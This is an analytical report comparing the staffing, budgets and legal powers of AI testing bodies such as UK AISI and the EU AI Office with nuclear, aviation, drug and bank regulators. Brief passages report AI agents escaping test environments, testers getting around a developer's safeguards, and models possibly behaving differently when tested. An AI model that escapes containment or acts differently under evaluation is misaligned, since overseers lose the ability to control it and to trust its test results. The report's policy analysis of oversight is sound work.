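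But supervisors had already found many of the problems. In late 2021 they criticised how the bank tested its ability to survive a sudden loss of deposits. In August 2022 they lowered its management rating and began preparing an agreement committing it to improvements, but hadn't finished it when the bank failed seven months later. At that point the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

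More staff might have spotted the danger earlier and finished the agreement sooner, but they wouldn't necessarily have made anyone act. According to the review, a policy shift had made supervisors less assertive, and staff felt they needed a lot of evidence before challenging a bank. A list of 31 findings may also have made it harder to see which ones could destroy the bank. The ECB has since given its supervisors a tiered system that puts severe findings first and lets them close minor ones more quickly.

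In October 2025 Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, announced plans to cut its supervision division in Washington from nearly 500 authorised posts to about 350 by the end of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025). The 30% cut applies only to that division, and most of the Fed's examiners work at its 12 regional banks. Michael Barr, who led the Silicon Valley Bank review, warned that the cuts would make it harder for supervisors to act quickly and forcefully, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025). He said the Fed had taken nearly a decade to build up its supervisory capacity.

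## Choosing what to divide by

The OCC and the NRC have almost the same number of staff, but the banks the OCC supervises take in nearly 20 times as much revenue as America's nuclear plants. That makes the OCC look small only if a supervisor's work grows with the industry's revenue. Every comparison between an AI body and an older regulator depends on a similar assumption about what determines the amount of work.

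### How large each industry is

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Anthropic had $16.96 billion (The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*). At that rate, the two companies would together bring in about $108 billion a year. That total leaves out Google, Meta and xAI, whose income from AI models is mixed with income from other businesses.

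Neither quarterly figure is likely to have been audited. Anthropic's comes from the documents for its share sale, for which American rules require audited accounts for full years but usually not for the latest quarters. OpenAI's comes from an unnamed person who knew what the company had told investors.

The companies also count sales differently. When a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian news report. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces. If the cloud companies kept 20% of those sales, counting them OpenAI's way would cut the $108 billion to about $101 billion, too small a change to matter here.

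Profit would be useless as a measure of size, because Anthropic and OpenAI both made operating losses in the third quarter. Anthropic lost $567 million and OpenAI lost $10.9 billion.

Investment in AI is much larger than revenue. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). This figure is unaudited because it is a plan, and it includes some spending on ordinary cloud computing. Anthropic has committed to nearly $900 billion of computing spending and OpenAI to about $750 billion, but much of this will pay for data centres that Amazon, Google and others are building, so adding it to the $725 billion would count many of the same buildings twice.

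The number of firms in the table is five, all American developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The number of models is 20 a year, based on the assumption that each firm releases four important ones. Including Chinese developers would raise both numbers.

The sizes of the older industries are rounded estimates, mostly for 2024. American reactors generate about 780 million megawatt-hours a year, which would sell for $35 billion at an assumed price of $45 per megawatt-hour. American banks earn roughly $1 trillion a year after paying interest, and the banks the OCC supervises hold about 65% of the industry's assets, so their share is about $650 billion. The figure for civil aircraft is the least certain and could easily be wrong by half.

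| Industry | Yearly revenue | Yearly investment | Firms | Supervised units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | $108 billion (2026) | $725 billion (2026) | 5 | 20 models |
| US nuclear power | $35 billion | $5 billion | About 20 | 95 reactors |
| US civil aircraft manufacturing | $100 billion | No comparable figure | 63 | No useful count |
| Medicines sold in the US | $490 billion | $100 billion (research) | No useful count | 61 applications |
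| Banks under the OCC | $650 billion | No comparable figure | 1,010 | 1,010 banks |

Some counts are missing because they would mislead. An aircraft "design" can be a new airliner or a replacement seat. Hundreds of drug companies have nothing on sale yet. A bank's main investments are loans, which aren't comparable with a data centre. The 63 aircraft firms are those that can approve some of their own work on the FAA's behalf, so the count excludes many small manufacturers.

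### What the ratios show

The table below shows each body's staff and budget divided by the size of its industry. Revenue and investment are in billions of dollars, and budgets are in millions. The EU AI Office has no budget row because it hasn't published a yearly figure.

| Body | Per $1 billion of revenue | Per $1 billion of investment | Per firm | Per supervised unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | | | | |
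| UK AISI | 250 ÷ 108 = 2.3 | 250 ÷ 725 = 0.34 | 250 ÷ 5 = 50 | 250 ÷ 20 = 12.5 |
| CAISSI (rough guess) | 15 ÷ 108 = 0.14 | 15 ÷ 725 = 0.02 | 15 ÷ 5 = 3 | 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75 |
| EU AI Office | 140 ÷ 108 = 1.3 | 140 ÷ 725 = 0.19 | 140 ÷ 5 = 28 | 140 ÷ 20 = 7 |
| NRC | 2,802 ÷ 35 = 80 | 2,802 ÷ 5 = 560 | 2,802 ÷ 20 = 140 | 2,802 ÷ 95 = 29.5 |
| FAA aircraft certification | 980 ÷ 100 = 9.8 | – | 980 ÷ 63 = 16 | – |
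| FDA drug centre | 5,813 ÷ 490 = 12 | 5,813 ÷ 100 = 58 | – | 5,813 ÷ 61 = 95 |
| OCC | 2,767 ÷ 650 = 4.3 | – | 2,767 ÷ 1,010 = 2.7 | 2,767 ÷ 1,010 = 2.7 |
| **Budget ($ million)** | | | | |
| UK AISI | 80 ÷ 108 = 0.74 | 80 ÷ 725 = 0.11 | 80 ÷ 5 = 16 | 80 ÷ 20 = 4 |
| CAISSI | 10 ÷ 108 = 0.09 | 10 ÷ 725 = 0.01 | 10 ÷ 5 = 2 | 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5 |
| NRC | 972 ÷ 35 = 28 | 972 ÷ 5 = 194 | 972 ÷ 20 = 49 | 972 ÷ 95 = 10.2 |
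| FAA aircraft certification | 379 ÷ 100 = 3.8 | – | 379 ÷ 63 = 6 | – |
| FDA drug centre | 2,230 ÷ 490 = 4.6 | – see staff row | – | 2,230 ÷ 61 = 37 |
| OCC | 1,200 ÷ 650 = 1.8 | – | 1,200 ÷ 1,010 = 1.2 | 1,200 ÷ 1,010 = 1.2 |

The missing calculation in the FDA's budget row is 2,230 ÷ 100, or $22 million per $1 billion of drug research.

The ranking changes a lot with the denominator. Per dollar of revenue, all three AI bodies have fewer staff than any of the older agencies, and CAISI has about a thirtieth as many as the OCC. Per firm, UK AISI and the EU AI Office have more staff than the FAA's certification service, and CAISI has about as many as the OCC. The NRC has many more staff than the AI bodies on every measure.

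Doubts about the inputs leave most of these rankings unchanged. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it adds half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. That would raise the centre's budget ratios by half, but it would still rank last per dollar of revenue. The FAA and the FDA are too close to rank on revenue because the aircraft figure is rough. The EU AI Office's per-firm ranking is the least certain, since its safety unit has just over 40 people, or only about eight per developer.

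### What each measure assumes

Dividing by revenue assumes that the need for oversight grows with sales. But if OpenAI halved its prices and sold the same amount, its revenue would fall by half while testers had just as much to do. A model that a company gives away may earn nothing and can still be dangerous. Revenue does partly reflect how widely people use a model, including for harm. According to Nolan, Anthropic thinks that customers whom it later caught violating its usage policies brought in between 5% and 7% of its 2026 revenue. Even 5% of its first-half revenue would be more than $800 million, about 80 times CAISI's yearly budget.

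Investment indicates future work better than present work, because a data centre under construction hasn't trained any models yet. It also shows how quickly developers can outspend the people who test their models. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. At that rate, it spends the equivalent of CAISSI's yearly budget about every five hours.

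Dividing staff by the number of firms gives Anthropic, valued at more than $1.4 trillion in a share sale, the same weight as a small-town bank. A frontier developer is more comparable to the largest banks than to the average bank the OCC supervises. CAISSI's three staff per developer equals the OCC's ratio of staff to banks, but this makes CAISSI look better staffed than it is.

Dividing by the number of models avoids this problem but assumes that every model takes about the same work. A small update may need a day of repeat tests, while a model with new hacking skills may need months. The number of models also depends on what counts as a new one. With 60 models a year instead of 20, UK AISI would have about four staff per model rather than 12.5.

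### Fixed costs, fast growth and a global market

A regulator needs some staff however few firms or reactors it oversees. This distorts staff per firm, as it does Britain's staff per reactor. Suppose a testing body needs 100 people to build tests and keep up with research, plus 20 for each developer. With five developers it needs 200 staff, or 40 per developer. With 50 it needs 1,100, or 22 per developer. A high number of staff per firm can therefore simply reflect a small number of firms, which is partly why the AI bodies do well on that measure.

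AI revenue also grows much faster than a government can change a budget. The table compares Anthropic's revenue with a constant budget of $10 million a year for the American centre. The 2026 revenue figure is the third quarter's revenue multiplied by four.

| Year | Anthropic's revenue | Centre's budget per $1 billion of that revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0.386 billion | 10 ÷ 0.386 = $26 million |
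| 2025 | $4.585 billion | 10 ÷ 4.585 = $2.2 million |
| 2026 | $67.8 billion | 10 ÷ 67.8 = $0.15 million |

In 2024 the centre had almost as much money per dollar of Anthropic's revenue as the NRC has per dollar of nuclear revenue. By late 2026 the centre's ratio had fallen by more than 99%, because Anthropic's revenue had grown while the centre's budget was the same. The ratio for the whole industry fell less, because OpenAI was larger than Anthropic in 2024, but any ratio based on AI revenue still needs a date.

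Even within one year, reasonable measures of a company's size can differ widely depending on the period chosen. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, up roughly 1,200% on the year before, according to Mint's *Anthropic raised $81 billion in IPO despite $104 billion loss*. That implies about $35 billion over the 12 months to September. But at the end of October the company gave its annualised revenue as $81 billion, more than twice as much.

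Annualised revenue can also be a poor guide to future revenue. OpenAI calculates its figure by combining income from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. That figure was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's forecast. The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* notes that Reuters couldn't verify the WSJ's report. Anthropic's quarterly growth also slowed, from 144% to 47%. A government that set a budget by assuming the spring's growth would continue would have overestimated the industry's revenue.

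Finally, developers sell worldwide, while each AI body works for one government or, in the EU's case, a group of them. One way to adjust for this is to assign each place a share of the $108 billion equal to its share of the world economy, about 3% for Britain, 17% for the EU and 26% for the United States.

| Body | Share of AI revenue | Staff per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 3% of 108 = $3.2 billion | 250 ÷ 3.2 = 78 |
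| EU AI Office | 17% of 108 = $18.4 billion | 140 ÷ 18.4 = 7.6 |
| CAISSI | 26% of 108 = $28.1 billion | 15 ÷ 28.1 = 0.5 |

On this measure, UK AISI nearly matches the NRC's 80 staff per $1 billion. The comparison overstates UK AISI's capacity, because testing a model takes as much work for a country with few buyers as for one with many. The measure is better for comparing how much each government contributes, and the United States contributes least even though the largest developers are American.

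### One ratio with less-than-proportional growth

One way to allow for size is to use the exponent of 0.60 that Eisenbach and colleagues estimated for bank supervision. The calculation below applies it to revenue instead of assets, which is a further assumption.

The OCC has 2.74 staff for each bank, and its average bank has revenue of about $0.64 billion. The five AI developers average $21.6 billion, or 33.5 times as much. The number of staff each developer needs is then:

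- In strict proportion to revenue: 2.74 × 33.5 = 92, or 460 for all five.
- With the exponent of 0.60: 2.74 × 33.5^0.60 = 22.5, or about 113 for all five.

UK AISI's 250 staff are just over half the proportional figure but more than twice the other, while CAISSI falls far short of both. For UK AISI, the choice of exponent therefore matters more than any uncertainty about its headcount.

The lower figure is probably too low. It is calculated as if all of the OCC's banks were average-sized, although a few giants have most of the assets, and it leaves out supervisors at the Fed and the FDIC. Supervisors also spend more time on the largest banks than the exponent implies, so a figure closer to 460 would suit anyone who wants the same extra caution for frontier AI.

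### Whether matching Britain would cost $850 million

Government spending is another possible denominator. The Institute for Progress claims, without showing the calculation, that the United States would spend $850 million a year on its AI centre if it devoted the same share of its government budget as Britain does.

Britain's government spends about £1.4 trillion a year, and the US federal government about $7.4 trillion. UK AISI's planned budget of £60 million is 0.0043% of the British total, and the same share of the US federal budget would be $317 million. The table repeats the calculation for other versions of UK AISI's budget, including the extra £120 million announced in October 2026.

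| UK AISI's yearly budget | Share of £1.4 trillion | Same share of $7.4 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| £60 million (current plan) | 0.0043% | $317 million |
| £66 million (2025/26) | 0.0047% | $349 million |
| £100 million (extra money over three years) | 0.0071% | $529 million |
| £180 million (extra money in one year) | 0.0129% | $951 million |

The $850 million claim is therefore about two and a half times too high, judged by the budgets available when the think tank made it. For the claim to be right, UK AISI would need a budget of about £160 million a year. Its budget could briefly reach that if the government spent most of the extra money in one year.

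The British total also includes spending by local councils, while the American total excludes spending by states and cities. Including it would raise American government spending to roughly $11 trillion and the matching sum to about $470 million, still far below $850 million.

The think tank may have used a narrower British total. Departmental budgets, which exclude most pensions, benefits and debt interest, come to roughly £600 billion. Dividing £66 million by that and multiplying by the whole federal budget gives about $810 million. This is only a guess at the method, but if it is right, the think tank made a mistake, because the federal budget includes pensions, benefits and interest.

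Other ways of matching Britain give different figures. Matching its spending per person would take $400 million a year, because the American population is about five times as large. Matching its spending as a share of the economy would take about $620 million, because the American economy is almost eight times as large. All these figures are at least 30 times CAISI's budget, so the think tank is right that the United States spends far less for its size. But they are a poor guide to what the centre needs. The Institute for Progress's own estimate, based on the centre's tasks, is $84 million, and the Federation of American Scientists estimates $67 million to $155 million.

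### Dividing by expected harm

People who want oversight to match the danger need a measure of risk. The usual measure is expected harm, which is the chance of a disaster in a given year multiplied by the loss it would cause. For example, a 1% yearly chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $1 billion a year.

Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a disaster by listing the ways a reactor could lose its cooling, such as a power cut followed by the failure of a backup generator. They work out how likely each sequence is from the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators, then add up the results to get the core-damage frequency. Published estimates for American reactors are often around one in 100,000 per reactor per year, and the NRC uses one in 10,000 as a safety benchmark.

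With 95 reactors, those figures mean a yearly chance of about 0.1% or 1%. The Japanese government estimated in 2016 that the 2011 Fukushima accident would cost roughly $200 billion, so the expected loss is between $190 million and $1.9 billion a year. This assumes that every damaged core would be as costly as Fukushima, which is pessimistic, since the damaged core at Three Mile Island released little radiation. But meltdowns have been more frequent than the engineers estimated, with major ones at five power reactors worldwide in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation, or one per 4,000 reactor-years.

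AI has no comparable record, so published estimates of its worst risks are opinions. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reports on a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent prediction record) gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), and the median answer was 5% for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human control. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at 10%.

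In the next table, each estimate is spread evenly over the years it covers, and the survey's 5% is assumed to cover a century. The cautious value for the loss is one year of world output, about $110 trillion. The other is $10 million for each of 8.2 billion lives, close to the value per life that American agencies use when they judge safety rules.

| AI risk estimate | Yearly chance | Expected loss at one year's output | Expected loss at $10 million a life |
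|---|---|---|---|
| Low (superforecasters) | 0.005% | $5.5 billion | $4.1 trillion |
| Middle (AI researchers) | 0.05% | $55 billion | $41 trillion |
| High (Ord) | 0.1% | $110 billion | $82 trillion |

The estimates run from $5.5 billion to $82 trillion a year, so the highest is about 15,000 times the lowest. Most of that gap comes from different ways of valuing the loss, since the high probability is only 20 times the low one. Counting the people who would never be born would widen the gap much further.

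The NRC spends between 50 cents and $5 for each dollar of expected nuclear loss. UK AISI spends about 1.5 cents for each dollar of expected AI loss, even using the lowest figure for that loss. But nuclear risk is low partly because the NRC has spent decades reducing it, so dividing by the remaining risk makes a successful regulator look too large. An AI body would also look better by this measure if AI became less likely to fail, even if AI became more dangerous to ignore, so the measure is a poor way to judge the body.

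An agency's budget is better judged by how much its work reduces the risk. At the lowest AI estimate, UK AISI would need to cut the expected loss by 1.5% to justify $80 million a year. At the highest estimate with the cautious value, it would need to cut the loss by only 0.07%. Someone who thinks AI can't cause extinction would need to consider smaller disasters. If the worst realistic event were a $10 billion cyber attack once every ten years, the expected loss would be $1 billion a year, and UK AISI would have to prevent 8% of it. UK AISI can't block a release, so whether it could prevent that much depends on how companies respond to its findings.

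## Legal powers compared with staff numbers

Staff counts don't show the difference in legal power between UK AISI and the EU AI Office. The EU AI Office has far fewer people able to test a model, but a developer that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, whereas ignoring UK AISI breaks no law.

In the table, "yes" means the law gives the body the power, and "voluntary" means the body can do the job only while companies agree. The EU row covers general-purpose models.

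| Body | Demand information | Test the product | Inspect premises | Approve before sale | Stop sale | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Voluntary | Voluntary | No | No | No | No |
| CAISSI | Voluntary | Voluntary | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| NRC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FAA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FDA drug centre | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Limited |
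| OCC | Yes | Yes | Yes | New banks only | Yes | Yes |

The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval, but it usually has to ask the company to recall a drug, and it has to go to court for most penalties. In the OCC's entries, "testing" means examining a bank's loans and systems, and "stopping a sale" means ordering the bank to give up an activity.

CAISSI's row also understates what the US government as a whole can do. A member of the House of Lords said in June 2026 that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to block non-US citizens from using its Mythos and Fable models, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISSI has no power to give such an order.

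### What the EU AI Office can do

The office's powers over developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It would normally use them in this order:

1. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand technical documents, summaries of training data and other evidence that a developer is following the rules. Each request must give a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline, and warn of possible fines.
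2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model if the documents aren't enough or if its scientific panel warns of a serious risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand technical access, including to source code.
3. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to obey the rules or reduce a risk. In extreme cases it can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise legally binding.
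4. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year, whichever is higher.

Article 101 also sets the 3% ceiling for developers that withhold information or access, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives 1% for those offences.

Because the maximum fine is based on the previous year's revenue, it is low relative to the current revenue of a fast-growing company. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.585 billion, so the largest fine it could face in 2026 is about $138 million, less than a day's revenue at its third-quarter rate. In 2027 the maximum will be at least $1 billion, because Anthropic's revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

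An order to withdraw a model could hurt a company more than a fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

Developers of models that went on sale before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The later deadline matters little for frontier models, since developers have already replaced most of their pre-August 2025 models.

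### How the office has used its powers

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or joined its informal talks on compliance. The office's compliance unit has only about 30 people, so those companies alone amount to about one per staff member.

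etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments. Until they are ready, the office will find it hard to make full use of its powers under Article 92, because it needs protected computers to test dangerous models safely.

On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about AI agents that had escaped from test environments, asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Companies have to report serious incidents, and Commissioner Virkkunen said they had done so. But the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing, and in those cases a legal demand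 to the developer can't produce the missing information.

A developer's engineers and contractors can also report it to the office through an anonymous inbox, and companies that build products on someone else's model can file complaints about it. These reports could reveal problems that would otherwise take many inspectors to find, though somebody still has to check each one.

Virkkunen announced no evaluations, required measures or fines in November, but said investigations were possible. Penalties could take years, judging by the Commission's record with online platforms. The Commission opened a case against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. A frontier model would probably have several successors in that time. Still, Christoph argues that platforms took the law more seriously once the Commission started asking questions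 and publishing preliminary findings, so the requests may already be having some effect.

### Britain's testers and their access

UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos before release, with the company's voluntary cooperation. By May 2026 the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about the same model without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. The Commission's enforcement powers hadn't yet taken effect, so it too was relying on Anthropic's cooperation. UK AISI's experienced testers may have made the company more willing to give it access.

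In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. By 11 October the administration had reversed its decision, according to a Telegraph story cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). For a few weeks, UK AISI had 100 or more technical staff but no assurance that they would see the next American models before release.

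A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. It couldn't force an American company to defy its own government, but it would give the company a reason to ask that government for permission.

Ministers have so far been reluctant to give UK AISI such a role. When a minister was asked in October 2025 whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions, he or she replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). In October 2026 AI minister Kanishka Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The government plans to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now in the House of Lords, to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power,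 no timetable and no obligation on developers. She added that the reporting duty might apply only to the operators of essential services that suffer an attack, according to IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

The House of Commons committee on business and science wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from UK AISI, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and delay or prohibit a release. UK AISI would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide how much risk was acceptable. This resembles France's old division between its nuclear authority and its technical institute. The separation would also let UK AISI's staff keep working closely with developers without having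 to punish them.

### CAISSI's independence and the White House accord

CAISI's access to models depends on voluntary agreements with developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). An executive order in June 2026 created a voluntary system for reviewing models before release and explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. The order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models the system covers. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, notes that the agency is an intelligence body, not a civilian regulator.

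About a week after the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order. The centre kept testing models internally, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. It still wasn't publishing in November, when the Associated Press wrote that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

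The administration also planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department made the move necessary. The three officials would be a fifth of the centre's staff if it has only about 15 people.

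Supporters think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics fear that officials could alter or soften its findings to please the technology industry. Outsiders can't easily check who is right. The White House cyber office refused to hand over key documents on the voluntary testing framework to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Publishing was the centre's main way to pressure a company without White House help, so the halt weakened the centre even if its staff and budget stayed the same.

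The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't fill the gap because it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, and it covers internal controls and outside auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The Associated Press notes that the administration hasn't said how it will monitor what the companies do. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what role government testing has if companies are also encouraged to set up or hire their own evaluators.

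### Evidence that publicity can replace inspections

Workplace safety offers better evidence than AI does, because inspectors visit thousands of fairly similar firms. California's safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), by Levine, Toffel and Johnson, compared 409 of these inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, with a margin of error from about 2% to 18%, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%.

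Random selection makes this strong evidence that inspections work. But the inspectors could enter a workplace and penalise its owner, so the study can't separate the effect of their visits from the effect of their powers.

Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) comes closer to measuring the effect of publicity alone. From 2009 the US federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, issued press releases about violations when the penalty exceeded a cutoff, usually around $40,000. Johnson compared what happened after penalties just above and just below the cutoff, since those cases were otherwise much alike. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to get the same improvement. At roughly 40 inspections per inspector a year, that is about a year's work for five inspectors.

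AI testers are unlikely to see such a large effect, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and newspapers already cover their failures heavily. OSHA's press releases also reported breaches of the law and the resulting fines, whereas a CAISSI report describes a weakness that may be legal. Even so, the result suggests that the halt on publication is a significant loss, because publishing a finished assessment takes far less work than testing another model.

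Legal powers can save staff too, as the FAA's cap on Boeing's production did.

### Two simple models of capacity

One way to combine staff and powers is to multiply them:

capacity = S × P

S is the body's staff as a share of what the job needs, and P is its power to get companies to act, also on a scale from 0 to 1. The other way is to assume that the scarcer of the two sets the limit:

capacity = the smaller of S and P

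The scores below are invented. The first body resembles UK AISI, and the second resembles the EU AI Office. Each then gains the same number of staff.

| Body | S | P | S × P | Smaller of S and P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many staff, weak powers | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| The same body with more staff | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Few staff, strong powers | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| The same body with more staff | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.4 |

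If a body has weak powers, the multiplication model predicts a small gain from extra staff, and the scarcity model predicts none. Both predict a large gain if the body has strong powers. In both models, powers are worthless without staff. Narayan gave an example of this in his speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). Britain's early factory laws achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them, and in 1833 the government appointed its first four factory inspectors.

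P has to include a company's own reasons to cooperate, such as protecting its customers and reputation, as well as legal powers. If P counted only legal powers, UK AISI and CAISI would score zero in both models however many people they hired, which is clearly wrong because developers have acted on their advice. In 2025 CAISI, the American centre, found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said the same year that it had restructured some of its safeguards after government testers found a way around them.

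These fixes cost little compared with delaying a valuable model, and they helped the companies as well as the public. The multiplication model seems about right for such problems, since more testers find more flaws and developers fix many of them. Johnson's result also fits this model better, because publicity substituted for extra inspections. The scarcity model doesn't allow that substitution when the agency lacks inspectors.

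The scarcity model fits better when acting on a finding would be expensive for a company. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, and one more would probably have made no difference. If UK AISI concluded that a developer should hold back an AI model worth billions of dollars, another 50 testers might make the evidence more convincing, but the developer could still release the model. To stop a dangerous release, Britain would therefore gain more from legal powers than from a much larger institute. The EU already has those powers and needs more people to use them.

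## Whether older hazardous industries are the right comparison

Comparing staff ratios is useful only if AI resembles the industries that the other regulators oversee. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that researchers often draw lessons for AI from nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance, and are fairly optimistic about adapting those industries' safety rules.

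### What frontier AI shares with older industries

The worst accidents in these industries are rare but enormous. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI, because the damage from either could exceed what the usual compensation schemes can pay. A company can lose no more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent a loss many times larger.

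Much of the harm would also fall on people who never chose the risk. Patients may suffer when an AI agent attacks their hospital's computers, even if neither they nor the hospital used the model. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that such harm is a reason to oversee AI developers closely. It adds that developers should have to work out suitable safety practices themselves, because officials have limited expertise and information.

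Customers can't do the checking either. Law, an economist who has written a history of American food and drug regulation, distinguishes experience goods, which buyers can judge after using them, from credence goods, which they can't judge even then. A chatbot's writing is an experience good, because customers can judge it by using it and switch to another chatbot if they dislike it. Its resistance to misuse by someone planning a biological attack is a credence good, because ordinary customers will never find out how strong that resistance is.

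Law also warns that established firms sometimes want regulation because it keeps out competitors. Some heads of AI companies have publicly supported approval rules for frontier models, according to *Certified Safe*. Their support is a reason to examine their proposals closely, but it doesn't make the rules bad, since honest firms also gain when a regulator exposes dangerous products.

### Objections to the comparison

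Regulators approve an aircraft to fly and a drug to treat a particular disease, but a frontier model has no single use to approve. The same model may help a student learn chemistry and a criminal build a bomb. This is a strong objection to drug-style approval but only a weak one to bank-style supervision, which covers everything a bank does. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Officials could then check how well a company protects its models from theft, regardless of how customers use them, while regulators of medicine and finance judged uses in their own fields. Under that approach, it would make more sense to compare regulators' staff and budgets per firm than per model.

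AI safety also lacks settled standards. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) takes clinical research and aviation as examples of mature oversight, but acknowledges that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about clinical endpoints or airworthiness. Early drug regulators had a similar problem. According to Swann's *The Formation and Early Work of the Drug Laboratory* (2005), a group of chemists tested similar samples of aconite, a plant drug, in 1906 using the method in the official drug handbook, and their results varied by 51% from the average. Another method cut the variation to 10%. The government's chemists had to develop reliable tests as well as use them, much as AI testers do now. AI testers also face a problem that those chemists didn't, because an AI model might behave differently when it is being tested.

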